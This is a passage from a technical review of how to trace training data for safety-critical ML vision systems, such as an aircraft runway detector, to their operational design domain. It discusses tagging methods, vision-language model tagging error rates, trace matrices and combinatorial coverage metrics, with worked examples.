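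- **Secondary concepts** help but may be absent, such as a control tower, taxiways or tyre marks.
- **Tertiary concepts** should make no difference, such as the colour of the vegetation or nearby mountains.
- **Quaternary concepts** indicate that the object is something else. Cars and a central divider, for example, belong to a motorway.

The classes help developers decide what to vary in the data. If a model relies on tyre marks, it needs to work without them too, because some runways have few. Cappi and colleagues regard reliance on the colour of the fields as a bias to eliminate, possibly by changing the training data. Developers find quaternary concepts by examining a trained model's false detections, so they can't complete this part of the description before training.

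A concept's importance also depends on distance. The piano and the runway number are useful from a few hundred metres, but from a few kilometres an observer relies more on the runway's outline and the surrounding airport. "Has a piano" describes the airport, so an image can satisfy it even if the stripes aren't visible.

### How the available images narrowed the domain

Cappi and colleagues state the ODD four times. The first version is the approach cone. The second adds that the runway has a piano (threshold markings), that the aircraft is within the approach cone of only one runway, and that this runway is fully visible. They restrict it to one runway because an object detector can't tell which of two parallel runways the pilot intends to use. The third version restates the domain for the detector as all the images that could be seen during such landings. They call this infinite set unusable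 without further description.

Requiring a fully visible runway removes every position in the cone closer than about 0.16 nautical miles to the aiming point. The aiming point is 300 metres past the start of the runway, so an aircraft 0.08 nautical miles (148 metres) from it has already flown over the near corners, and a forward-facing camera can't see them. The table still permits positions this close, so a developer who built cells from the table alone would look for images that can't meet the visibility requirement.

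Limits in the image source led to the fourth version. Labelling enough real footage would have cost too much, so the team generated images with Google Earth Studio, which could not simulate bad weather or produce realistic night scenes. The team judged that these limits were not critical and passed them back up to the system's ODD, which now allowed only clear daylight without cloud or precipitation. The landing task itself did not require this change.

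Restricting the ODD to clear daylight is legitimate if the people responsible for the whole system accept it. Cappi and colleagues say that developers must feed restrictions back for negotiation and make sure the system is switched off outside its ODD. This makes the landing aid less useful, since pilots probably need help most in poor visibility. The team later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can vary weather and light, and called the daylight restriction obsolete. But they had run all their quality checks on the clear-daylight version, so those checks provide no evidence about rain or darkness.

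### What the LARD checks established

The study sets four DQRs and reports how far the dataset meets each:

| DQR | Demand | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | The source can supply appropriate data | Choice of generator; the comparison with real images is future work | Open |
| Completeness | The data cover the stated conditions and scenarios | Plots of aircraft positions and a map of airports | Positions throughout the cone; airports around the world |
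| Representativeness | The data cover each parameter's range and follow its specified distribution | Comparison of image features in the training and test sets | Similar distributions, with few large runways |
| Accuracy | Labels match the true values | Automatic projection of the runway corners | Met, according to the authors |

The completeness check relies on looking at plots, which show three of the six parameters and omit yaw, pitch and roll. Randomly sampled training positions fill the whole cone. The synthetic test set has fewer points but still covers a variety of positions. The chosen airports have different runway surfaces, lengths and markings, and their surroundings range from snow to cities.

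To check representativeness, the team measured features of the images. Runway centres were spread evenly around the middle of the frame, with few near the top or bottom, partly because of the limits on pitch and partly because users have to crop out a watermark. Most of the boxes around runways were 0.5 to 1.5 times as tall as they were wide, and most runways filled 20% to 80% of their box. Nearly all boxes were larger than 25 × 25 pixels, big enough for a person to detect the runway. Very large boxes were rare, which Cappi and colleagues warn may bias the model when the aircraft is close to landing.

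These comparisons assume that the test set accurately represents the image-level ODD. They show that the training and test sets resemble each other, which is weaker than showing that either resembles real landings. The same generator produced the training images and most of the test images, so comparing them can't reveal what the generator is unable to draw. The real footage in the test set provides a small independent check. Its runways tended to be nearer the bottom right of the frame than those in the synthetic images, apparently because of where the cameras were mounted in the cockpits. Some real images may also have hidden runway corners, which would put them outside an ODD that requires the whole runway to be visible.

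### How finely to divide a condition

Once a condition is measurable, someone must decide how to divide it into parts. In an example from Aravantinos and Diehl, "urban" was too coarse because every image linked to it. They also describe the opposite error, where the parts are so fine that many have little or no data and full coverage becomes unreachable.

Suppose a developer has 6,000 images of approaches by day and at dusk, spread over the LARD range of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles. If the only condition is "on approach", all 6,000 images link to it, and so would any other picture of a landing. Three distance bands and two kinds of light give six cells with an average of 1,000 images each. Bands one metre wide give 5,408 × 2 = 10,816 cells. Even if every image fell into a different cell, 4,816 cells would be empty, so coverage could not exceed about 55%. Each added parameter multiplies the number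 of cells.

The main sign that a division is too coarse is that many items fall into one part, and the main sign that it is too fine is that many parts are nearly empty. Aravantinos and Diehl don't say how many items are too many or too few. A part is also probably too coarse if its items differ in ways that experts consider important, or if the model does well on some and badly on others. The division is probably too fine if nobody can tell apart the images in neighbouring parts, such as approaches from 2,000 and 2,001 metres. If people disagree about where an item belongs, the definition may need work. Aravantinos and Diehl ask, for example, whether a stretch of motorway inside the city limits counts as urban.

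They also argue that the right level of detail depends on the dataset, so developers may have to set or revise it after collecting at least some of the data. They admit that this is an odd way to treat a requirement. It is also risky, because merging categories can hide a gap in the data. The runway detector's 950 usable images, for example, include none of far runways at dusk. Merging day and dusk leaves two cells, with 650 near images and 300 far ones, and raises coverage from 75% to 100% without adding any images.

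Basing each boundary on a reason that doesn't depend on the counts protects against this. For example, the LARD experts observed that different markings matter at different distances, which is a good argument for a boundary roughly where the piano becomes legible. Another reason is a change in what the system can do, as with ISO's limit for light rain. A third is a difference in what the system must achieve. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) attach requirements to subsets of the ODD, which they call partial operational domains. For one subset of a motorway lane detector's domain, they require the model to find more than 91% of lane markings and more than 99.5% of its detections to be correct. They leave the method for choosing the subsets to later work. The developer should write down the reason for each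 boundary before measuring coverage, and explain any later change.

### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Experts can't always state the conditions in advance, particularly when many parameters depend on one another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose to compute the ODD from records of operation. Each recorded state becomes an anchor point surrounded by a bell-shaped function, whose value is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, the method combines the values α_i(x) from all N anchors into one affinity:

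α(x) = 1 − (1 − α_1(x)) · (1 − α_2(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

If three anchors contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 and the rest nothing, the affinity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.76. The condition is inside the ODD if the affinity reaches a threshold. The functions are wider where anchors are close together and narrower around isolated ones, so a single stray record adds little to the domain. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold using records held back from the anchors and a stated tolerance for wrongly excluding valid conditions. If they also have examples of forbidden conditions, they shrink the nearby functions until the affinity at each example is low enough.

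They tested the method on VCAS and HCAS, whose true domains they knew, using 622,110 anchors for VCAS and 385,925 for HCAS. More than 99% of the test conditions in the derived domains were also in the true domains. However, with the threshold set to tolerate 10% wrongful exclusions, the derived domains contained only 59% of the valid test conditions for VCAS and 46% for HCAS, because large parts of the true domains contained no recorded states. The researchers had generated half of the test conditions close to recorded states, so the method probably recovered an even smaller share of the whole domain.

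The method is much better than drawing the tightest convex boundary around all the points, which also encloses any holes between them. When Christensen and colleagues cut a region out of the VCAS domain, the convex boundary wrongly admitted 54.7% of test points from that region. Their method admitted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% after they supplied examples from the region as forbidden conditions.

A domain derived this way describes where data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the ODD includes dangerous conditions if they appear in the records and omits valid ones that nobody recorded. They drew their test conditions from the same processes as the anchors and did not examine what happens when operation later differs from the records. They offer the method as a supplement to expert definition, chiefly for areas with little expertise.

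The greatest danger for tracing is circularity, where the ODD is derived from the same data that will be checked against it. Suppose that the developer of the runway detector derives its ODD from its own 1,000 images, which include 50 night scenes that don't belong there and no distant runways at dusk. The derived domain will probably reflect the data, including night and omitting distant runways at dusk. If so, every condition has data and every image matches a condition, so both tracing figures reach 100% and neither fault is detected. Holding back some of the images to set the threshold doesn't help, because they also include no distant runways at dusk.

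Werner and colleagues warn against this practice. They allow developers to explore existing datasets for attributes that the experts missed, but not to generate an ODD from those datasets alone, since a dataset may not represent the real operating environment. All four researchers behind the data-derived method also co-wrote that framework, which appeared a month later. The framework paper calls it unclear whether EASA would accept an ODD specified from collected data, and assumes that the ODD has to come from the system's requirements.

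The two kinds of domain are most useful when developers build them separately and compare them. Conditions that appear only in the experts' version show where data may be missing. If a condition appears only in the version derived from the data, either the experts forgot it or there is reason to question the data items behind it.

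## Making and maintaining the links between conditions and data items

To link an image to the cell "far, dusk, wet", a developer needs to know how far away the runway was, how light it was and whether the surface was wet. Each of these facts is a tag, metadata giving the item's value for one ODD parameter. Developers can plan the tags before collecting data, read them from sensor logs, generate them along with synthetic images, or have people or AI models assign them afterwards. Some methods produce far more wrong tags than others, and a wrong tag can hide a gap in the data or make a useful image look unwanted.

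### Specifying the data in advance

Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, propose writing a dataset specification from the ODD. Their proposal comes from Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI in industry. The specification lists every attribute that should vary across the data. It can also state which elements are mandatory, the conditions for collecting them and the rules for verifying them. The developer then uses the attributes as the dimensions for sampling.

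For a runway detector, the entry for light might permit the values day and dusk, and require a clock time and GPS position for every image. It might define dusk as the period after sunset when the sun is less than 6° below the horizon. A program could then calculate each image's light tag, and a verification rule could reject any image without a clock time. A developer who inherits a dataset has to reconstruct such information from whatever metadata came with it.

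A collection plan shows only which conditions each data item was meant to capture. If a crew sets out to film wet runways but arrives after they have dried, the files may still be tagged "wet" unless somebody checks the footage.

### Where the tags come from

Sensor logs work best for what a vehicle measures about itself. *X-World* (2026), a study of AI models that generate driving video, combines four sources of tags. The tags for the vehicle's own behaviour come mainly from position and motion sensors. One perception network tags moving traffic, and another tags fixed features such as lane lines. The 50 environmental tags come mainly from a general-purpose vision-language model (VLM), which answers questions about images. They include weather, lighting and the state of the road surface, which a vehicle's logs often lack.

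With synthetic data, the tags exist before the images. In the LARD generator that Cappi and colleagues describe, the user chooses a runway and the number of images, and a script writes a scenario file with the aircraft's positions. The simulator renders the images and writes an accompanying information file, and a final module adds the runway corners. The distance tag is therefore as accurate as the geometry. A tag such as "mist" is less certain, because it records what the developer asked the simulator to draw, and the result may not look the way real mist does to a camera.

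For real landing footage, Cappi and colleagues suggest using the time left to landing as a proxy for the missing distance, since aircraft land at comparable speeds. They use it to compare the overall distributions of real and synthetic images, but it is less suitable for assigning single images to cells. Fifty seconds before landing, an aircraft flying at 120 knots is 1.7 nautical miles away, while one at 160 knots is 2.2 nautical miles away. If the boundary between two distance bands is at 2 nautical miles, images from these two aircraft belong in different bands, but their identical time tags would put them in the same one.

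Human annotators need a fixed vocabulary and some automatic checks. *CROWD* (2026) presents a dataset of 107,407 segments of YouTube dashcam video, for which curators entered the place and time of day in a web form. The form accepts only permitted labels and rejects any segment that overlaps one already in the dataset. For some channels, a program proposes segments and tags, but a curator reviews every proposal before it enters the dataset. The dataset gives no recording dates because the curators could not verify them consistently. Omitting them is sensible for tracing too, because an engineer who inferred the season from the upload date would tag summer footage uploaded in January as winter.

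### How often automatic tags are wrong

Annotating images by hand is expensive, so developers increasingly use vision-language models (VLMs) to tag them. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), which presents a dataset of unusual driving situations, compared tags from the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B with human tags on 7,450 frames. The two agreed on the time of day in every frame, on visibility in 88.7%, on weather in 83.6%, on road structure in 82.3% and on the type of scenario in 76.5%. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, since the human tags may also be wrong.

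In *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on weather alone, using 100 frames from northern Europe for each combination of weather and time of day. They counted "fog" as correct for both light and dense fog.

| Weather | Correct by day | Correct at night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
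| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

The average over these eight groups is 63%, well below the 84% agreement on weather in *AnchorReasoning*. A tagger's overall score depends on how many hard cases the test contains, so a developer can't assume it will hold on another dataset. Two other models also recognised only 4% and 5% of the frames with light fog at night.

High overall accuracy can also hide failure on a rare class. In *Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models* (2025), the best model for time of day tagged 90.7% of images correctly but had an F1 score of only 54.1%. F1 combines the share of a class's images that the model finds with the share of the model's tags for that class that are correct. The best model for weather had an accuracy of 76.7% and an F1 score of 37.5%.

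*AnchorReasoning* used a simple program to identify the colour of traffic lights from their pixels. The program agreed with human annotators on 97.8% of lights, but found only 42% of the yellow ones in one part of the test data and 59% in another. Looser colour thresholds raised the 42% to 87%, but then only 6% of the program's "yellow" tags were correct. *AnchorReasoning* therefore used the program to tag red and green lights and human annotators to tag yellow ones.

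The number of conditions matters as well. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested four VLMs on 232 concepts from an extended version of ISO's road taxonomy, with ten images of each. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right concept for 73% of the images, and GPT-4o for 72%. In a comparison of prompts, GPT-4o scored 40% with a plain list of all 232 concepts and 73% with five specialised prompts that divided up the task and included definitions and reasoning steps. The five prompts used about 24,500 tokens of instructions per image, compared with 1,400 for the plain list.

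Each image in this test had only one annotated concept, so Ünal and colleagues could not count false tags. They could count them on a second dataset of street scenes, which had fewer and more common elements. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 97.7% of those elements, but 29% of its detections were false. GPT-4o detected 92.2%, and 18% of its detections were false. They conclude that VLMs are usable for offline work, where people can correct the errors, but not as the only on-board means of detecting whether a vehicle is inside its ODD.

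Better definitions seem to help considerably. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* (Barzamini, Ramesh et al., 2025) refines vague ODD attributes into precise specifications, then uses AI to look for them in datasets. It reports accuracy of up to 96.8% for types of lane marking and 97.8% for road users. But these are distinct objects with visible edges, which makes them easier to recognise than light fog.

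The models in these tests are small or date from 2025 or earlier, so stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes. But some errors have causes that a better model can't remove. A single frame may not contain enough evidence of the weather. In *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025), a VLM recognised every snowy scene but mistook some rainy scenes for clear ones when the signs of rain were faint. The model may also use a word differently from the annotators. Of the 200 clear frames that Yoo and colleagues tested, the model tagged 53 as snow, and in 47 of these it also reported a snow-covered road. It may have used the tag for snow on the ground, while the annotators meant falling snow. If an ODD has a parameter for the road surface, many of those tags could be correct.

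### What a wrong tag does in each direction

The effect of a wrong tag depends on where the item really belongs.

| Error | Forward tracing | Backward tracing |
|---|---|---|
| An item from one required cell has the tags of another | One cell looks emptier than it is, the other fuller | The item looks justified, but by the wrong condition |
| An item from a required cell has a missing tag, or a tag outside the ODD | The cell looks emptier than it is | A useful item looks untraced, and the developer may remove it |
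| An item from outside the ODD has the tags of a required cell | The cell looks fuller than it is | An unwanted item looks justified |

Undercounting the data in a cell sends the developer on an unnecessary collection trip, but overcounting is more dangerous because nobody looks for the missing data. Rare conditions are the most vulnerable to overcounting. Suppose that a dataset has 1,000 clear frames and 100 frames with falling snow, and that the tagger performs as it did for Yoo and colleagues, with day and night results combined. It tags 265 of the clear frames (26.5%) and about 90 of the snowy frames as snow. The developer therefore sees about 355 frames tagged as snow, but about three quarters of them show no falling snow.

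Errors also accumulate, because an item reaches the right cell only if all its tags are right. If the disagreements in *AnchorReasoning* were independent, all five tags would match the human ones in 1.000 × 0.887 × 0.836 × 0.823 × 0.765 = 47% of frames. The disagreements probably cluster in difficult frames, which would raise this figure, but it can't exceed 76.5%, the rate for the tag with the lowest agreement. A developer who adds a parameter to make the cells more precise may therefore make the links less reliable.

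### The support function

Rabe's research plan defines the links formally with a "support function", which maps each scenario to its data points. Each scenario combines a motion model for the system's own vehicle, motion models for nearby vehicles, and a description of the environment, such as a highway with at least 500 lux of light. Logical constraints exclude implausible combinations, such as a car crossing a two-lane highway.

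The plan defines the function and its quality properties in words. They are easy to write in symbols if each required cell counts as a scenario. As before, C is the set of required cells, D the dataset and T the set of links (d, c). The support of a cell c, and the inverse for an item d, are:

supp(c) = { d ∈ D : (d, c) ∈ T }

supp⁻¹(d) = { c ∈ C : (d, c) ∈ T }

The first expression gives all the items linked to a cell, and the second gives all the cells linked to an item. An item is untraced if supp⁻¹(d) is empty. If the cells don't overlap, no item has more than one link. Scenarios can overlap, so the same recording can support two of them, for example when one allows speeds up to 50 km/h and the other allows speeds from 30 to 80 km/h.

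Rabe names three properties, which can take the following form:

- **Completeness:** |{ c ∈ C : supp(c) ≠ ∅ }| / |C|, the share of required cells that have at least one item.
- **Sufficient support:** |supp(c)| ≥ n_c for every c in C, meaning that each cell has at least the minimum number of items, n_c, set for it.
- **Support distribution:** | |supp(c)| / |T| − p_c | ≤ ε for every c in C, meaning that each cell's share of the links is within a tolerance ε of its specified share, p_c.

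The small runway detector had 500, 300, 150 and 0 images in its four required cells. Three of the four cells contain images, so completeness is 3/4. If each cell needs at least 200 images, only two have sufficient support. The cells' shares of the links are 53%, 32%, 16% and 0%, but whether this distribution is acceptable depends on the specified shares. Rabe wants the dataset to be an "unbiased" representation of the ODD, but doesn't state whether that means equal shares or the frequencies expected in operation. To check the training, validation or test set separately, the developer substitutes it for D.

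Rabe embeds the function in a process with five steps:

1. Describe the ODD in ordinary language.
2. Identify its dimensions, such as road type and weather.
3. Write the formal ODD as a list of scenarios.
4. Analyse an existing dataset along the dimensions from step 2.
5. Adapt the dataset by removing data points that no scenario needs and adding data for scenarios with too few.

Step 4 is the weak point of this process. Rabe infers that a dataset partially satisfies the scenarios if it has samples for every dimension, but such a dataset can still lack samples for some combinations of conditions. For the small runway detector, a developer who checked one dimension at a time would find samples of far runways and samples at dusk, but would miss that there are none of far runways at dusk. The developer therefore has to calculate the support of each scenario before deciding what to add. The plan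 also doesn't specify how to establish that a data point is an instance of a scenario, so the result depends on the tagging methods and their errors.

### A working tool for runway signs

In the *Runway Sign Classifier* study, the developers built DataTrace, a tool that makes such links. Their system reads airport signs through a camera on the aircraft, and they generated its images in flight simulators. They turned the operating conditions into written data requirements for three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and ranges of distance, camera height and sideways offset. Each requirement has a short tag, such as SNOW, and the developers tagged the image files while preparing them. DataTrace fetches the requirements from the project's requirements database and creates and stores the links to the files.

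DataTrace produces a matrix in which each row gives a requirement's tag, the number of images linked to it and a link that opens them. It also draws a histogram of the number of images per requirement, which the developers used to examine coverage and how evenly the images were spread. They then reviewed a sample of the images to see whether each complied with the requirements linked to it.

The published matrix has 180 images at dawn, 156 in the morning, 144 at dusk and 72 in the afternoon, or 552 in total. For weather, it has 228 fair, 108 rain, 96 fog and 48 snow, or only 480 in total, so at least 72 images have no weather tag. A search for images without any link would miss them because all 552 also link to a general requirement for distance. Backward tracing has to check that each item has a value for every parameter, not just that it has at least one link.

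The single row for distance is also too coarse. The written requirements distinguish three bands between 10 and 16 metres, but the row would look the same if all 552 images came from one band. And because each row concerns one condition, the matrix can't show whether any of the 48 snow images were taken at dusk.

Review by sampling works better if the developer draws a separate sample for each tag. A random sample of 60 from all 552 images would contain about five with snow, too few to reveal an error rate for that tag unless it is very high. If a reviewer checks 60 random images from a large group and finds no wrong tags, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the group's tags are wrong. There are only 48 snow images, so the reviewer can check them all.

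The study leaves qualifying its tracing tools to future work. In aviation, tool qualification means showing that a tool is reliable enough to replace a manual check. Until DataTrace is qualified, people have to verify its output.

### An invented example with fifteen required cells

Consider a larger, invented version of the runway detector, with three parameters:

- **Distance:** near (less than 1 nautical mile), mid (from 1 to less than 2) and far (from 2 to 3).
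- **Light:** day and dusk.
- **Surface:** dry, wet and snow.

These values make 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 cells. The developer excludes snow at dusk, which removes three cells, one for each distance, and leaves 15 required cells. Of the dataset's 12,000 images, 10,800 link to a required cell and 1,200 are untraced, so backward tracing accounts for 90% of the images.

The full matrix has 12,000 rows and 15 columns. An entry is 1 if the image belongs to the cell and 0 if it doesn't. The following extract has six rows and three of the columns:

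| Image | Tags | Near, day, dry | Mid, day, snow | Far, dusk, wet | Total over all 15 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00017 | 0.6 nautical miles, day, dry | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 00018 | 2.4 nautical miles, dusk, wet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 04102 | 1.3 nautical miles, day, snow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 04103 | 1.3 nautical miles, dusk, snow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 07550 | 2.1 nautical miles, night, dry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
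| 11986 | distance missing, day, wet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum of a column is the support of a cell, which is used for forward tracing. The sum of a row is the number of cells an image belongs to, which is used for backward tracing. The last three images each have a row total of 0, for different reasons. Image 04103 shows an excluded combination, image 07550 has a value outside the ODD, and image 11986 may well belong to a required cell but lacks the tag needed to confirm it.

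### Keeping the links valid

A link can become wrong even if nobody edits it, because it depends on the cell's definition, the item's content and the tags. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, recommend putting the data under version control together with its labels, timestamps, locations and other metadata, and recording each change as an engineering change order, the formal document manufacturers use for design changes. A hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, shows whether an image or its metadata has changed. The runway-sign developers used Git, a version control system for text, with DVC, an extension that keeps the large image files on a separate server and gives Git a small text file to track.

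To trace to an ODD, the developer should version the ODD as well and store with each link the version it refers to. The record also needs the source of each tag, including the version of any model and prompt that produced it. The amount of rechecking then depends on the change, as the invented example shows:

| Change | Required cells afterwards | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Allow snow at dusk | 18 | Untraced images with the tags dusk and snow |
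| Add night, but not with snow | 21 | Untraced night images, and images near the boundary between dusk and night |
| Move the boundary between near and mid to 1.2 nautical miles | 15 | Images from 1 to 1.2 nautical miles |
| Add a parameter for rain, with the values yes and no | Up to 30 | All 12,000 images, since none has the new tag |
| Replace the camera | 15 | Whether the old images still resemble what the model will receive |
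| Replace the tagging model or its prompt | 15 | All tags that the developer regenerates, with a new estimate of the error rate |

Adding a value to a parameter takes much less work than adding a parameter. Moving a boundary takes little work if the developer has stored the measured distance, but if the metadata records only "near" or "mid", somebody has to measure the images again.

A new camera creates a different problem. An old image of a far runway at dusk still belongs in the same cell of the matrix, but it may no longer resemble the images the model will receive. If the new lens has half the focal length, the runway appears half as wide. For the hypothetical camera described earlier, a runway 3 nautical miles away would shrink from about 17 pixels across to about 9. Durand and colleagues give a new sensor as a reason to remove outdated data.

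A larger ODD also affects the rest of the safety work. *Cross-Domain Safety Analysis to Support ODD Expansion for Autonomous Systems* (Fraunhofer IESE, 2025) describes how this happens when a company widens a small initial ODD, takes its system to another region, or moves it to another field, such as from warehouses to public roads. Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, has built a prototype that follows links from elements of the environment to safety requirements and picks out the requirements that need attention after a change. The article gives no figures for the effort saved, and the institute sells related services. The prototype's links lead to safety documents, but a developer could extend the same search to data items.

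Data collected during operation need the same checks as the original dataset. Durand and colleagues expect developers to add data that target a model's failures. Cappi and colleagues want further data work to be guided by problems found while verifying the model, such as too few images of certain airports. A developer can place the new recordings in a holding area, tag them and trace them in both directions before releasing a new version of the dataset. Data chosen because the model failed on them will overrepresent difficult conditions, so developers should record why they added each item.

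The developer also has to assign each new recording to the training, validation or test set. Durand and colleagues propose that a separate quality or certification team keep the test set hidden from the model's developers, with proof required that nobody used its items in development. A recording of a failure that the developers have already studied therefore belongs in the training or validation set. Neighbouring frames from the same landing should go in the same set because they are nearly identical.

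Some field recordings will link to no required cell even though their tags are correct. For example, if the landing aid was switched on at night, the system failed to enforce its ODD, and the people responsible for the whole aircraft need to know. Adding the images to the training set or deleting them would not fix that failure.

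## Measuring which combinations of conditions the data cover

With a list of required cells and a table of links, a developer can do forward tracing by counting. The basic measure is the coverage ratio, called completeness in Rabe's plan. It is the number of required cells that contain data divided by the total number of required cells.

In software engineering, coverage usually means the share of a program's code that the tests run. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a Collins Aerospace presentation, points out that tests reach 100% of a neural network too easily, and that the figure can't reveal insufficient data. Almost any image runs the same code. Cofer asks whether developers could measure the completeness of training data in "scenario space" instead of "pixel space". Counting cells is one way to do this, because an engineer can list combinations of distance,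 light and surface but not all possible images.

### From parameters to a percentage

The larger invented runway detector has 15 required cells, which are the combinations of three distances, two kinds of light and three surfaces, excluding snow at dusk. In the extract from its trace matrix, image 00018 is linked to the cell for far, dusk and wet. Suppose it is the only image in that cell, and a reviewer opens it and sees a dry runway. Correcting the tag moves the image to another cell and leaves the original one empty. Suppose also that nobody has photographed a distant runway in snow.

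| Distance and light | Dry | Wet | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, day | Data | Data | Data |
| Near, dusk | Data | Data | Excluded |
| Mid, day | Data | Data | Data |
| Mid, dusk | Data | Data | Excluded |
| Far, day | Data | Data | Empty |
| Far, dusk | Data | Empty | Excluded |

Thirteen of the 15 required cells contain data, so coverage is 87%. Before the correction it was 14 of 15, or 93%, because a single mislabelled image was enough to fill a cell. (A developer would normally demand more than one image per cell.)

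A developer can also count something less demanding than full combinations. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) gives a general definition for combinations of any *t* parameters:

CC^t(D) = |D^t| / |U^t|

U^t is the set of valid combinations of *t* values, each from a different parameter, and D^t is the subset that appears in the dataset D. The developer counts single values when *t* = 1, pairs when *t* = 2, and full cells when *t* equals the number of parameters.

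The detector has 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 single values. These form six pairs of distance and light, nine of distance and surface, and five of light and surface (six minus the excluded pair of dusk and snow), for a total of 20 valid pairs.

| Criterion | Required | With data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Full combinations | 15 | 13 | 87% |

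The missing pair is far and snow. Snow at dusk is outside the ODD, so a distant runway in snow can appear only by day, and that cell is empty. The other empty cell, a distant wet runway at dusk, doesn't produce a missing pair, because the dataset has distant dry runways at dusk, distant wet runways by day and nearer wet runways at dusk.

The difference between criteria can be much larger. Nine images are enough to cover all 20 pairs:

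- near, mid and far, each by day in snow
- near, dusk, dry and near, day, wet
- mid, day, dry and mid, dusk, wet
- far, dusk, dry and far, day, wet

A developer with only these nine images could report 100% pairwise coverage while six of the 15 cells, or 40%, were empty.

A statement that "the data cover 95% of the ODD" is therefore close to meaningless unless the developer also states whether it counted values, pairs or cells, how many items a cell needed to count as covered, and which of the training, validation and test sets the figure describes. The exclusions matter just as much. If snow at dusk were required after all, coverage would drop to 13 of 18 cells, or 72%, and if the developer excluded the two empty cells, it would rise to 100% without any new images. The total can also hide where the gaps are. In this example, coverage is 100% for near and mid distances but only 60% for far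 ones.

### How fast the cells multiply

If the parameters have m₁, m₂, …, m_k values, they form m₁ × m₂ × … × m_k cells before exclusions. Each new parameter multiplies the number of cells, whereas the number of pairs grows only by the new parameter's pairings with the existing ones. With five values per parameter, the totals are:

| Parameters | Full combinations | Pairs of values |
|---|---|---|
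| 3 | 125 | 75 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 250 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,125 |
| 20 | About 95 trillion | 4,750 |

With ten parameters, 12,000 images could fill at most 0.12% of the cells. But each image covers 45 pairs of values, one for each pair of parameters, so a few dozen well-chosen images might cover all 1,125 pairs. This is the attraction of pairwise coverage, which software testers used long before anyone applied it to training data.

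### Pairwise coverage of camera data

Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch gave an early demonstration for images in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020). They started from a simulated scene in which a child crosses the road at an intersection in front of an approaching car. Ten parameters describe the scene, including the time of day, the state of the road and the pedestrian's contrast with the background, and together they give 11,520 combinations. For illustration, the researchers assumed that a wet or icy road always reflects light, which removed 2,304 combinations and left 9,216.

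They then used PICT, a free tool that chooses a small set of tests containing every valid combination of *t* values at least once:

| Parameters combined | Combinations to cover | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 21 |
| 3 | 2,217 | 73 |
| 5 | 29,600 | 544 |
| 8 | 75,424 | 4,393 |
| All 10 | 9,216 | 9,216 |

Twenty-one tests cover every pair but only 0.2% of the full combinations.

Choosing tests at random was less efficient. In repeated trials, 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs and 50 missed about three. A set of 100 usually covered every pair but sometimes missed one or two. Ordinary driving would probably leave more gaps than random draws from a list, because icy roads are rarer than dry ones.

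PICT can also start from data a developer already has. Eight existing versions of the intersection scene covered 175 of the 321 pairs, or 54.5%, and PICT generated 15 more to cover the remaining pairs. Each new version is a combination of values, such as night, fog and an icy road, which the developer can render in a simulator or have a film crew record.

The approach needs few additional tests when the ODD grows. For a second model, with 15 parameters for roads and lanes, Gladisch and colleagues needed 420 tests to cover all pairs of parameter values, out of 1.8 trillion possible combinations. Adding road friction, with four values, quadrupled the number of combinations, but a fresh run of PICT still produced 420 tests. Reusing the old tests, all with normal friction, required 63 additional ones. If friction had varied at random in the old tests, they would usually have needed no additions.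 A developer collecting images therefore benefits from letting conditions vary even before they are in the ODD, provided that someone can still determine the tags later.

Gladisch and colleagues also measured pair coverage in two public driving datasets. Cityscapes lacked the detailed metadata they wanted, so they used the objects in each image instead. Each of 34 classes, such as "tunnel" or "bicycle", became a parameter with the values present and absent, which gives 2,244 pairs of values. The 2,307 training images covered 89.8% of these pairs, and the 464 validation images covered 82.9%. A larger dataset from Audi, with 10,557 images and 38 classes, covered 96.4% of 2,812 pairs.

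These percentages depend heavily on which combinations are required. In the Cityscapes training set, three of the 34 classes are each present in every image or in none: the camera car itself, the area outside the region of interest, and licence plates. At least 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs involve one of these classes. A developer who judged them irrelevant to the ODD could drop them and report about 98% coverage instead of 89.8%. That might well be justified, since developers don't need images in which the camera car isn't visible. The validation set's lack of tunnels is a more serious gap. None of the figures covers weather or light, so they don't show whether either dataset would suit an ODD that includes rain at night.

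### Whether pairs are enough

The argument for measuring coverage of pairs, rather than larger combinations, comes from experience with conventional software. According to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), software failures typically involve one or two parameters, and generally fewer than six. If two particular values together trigger a fault, any test that includes both can expose it, whatever values the other parameters take.

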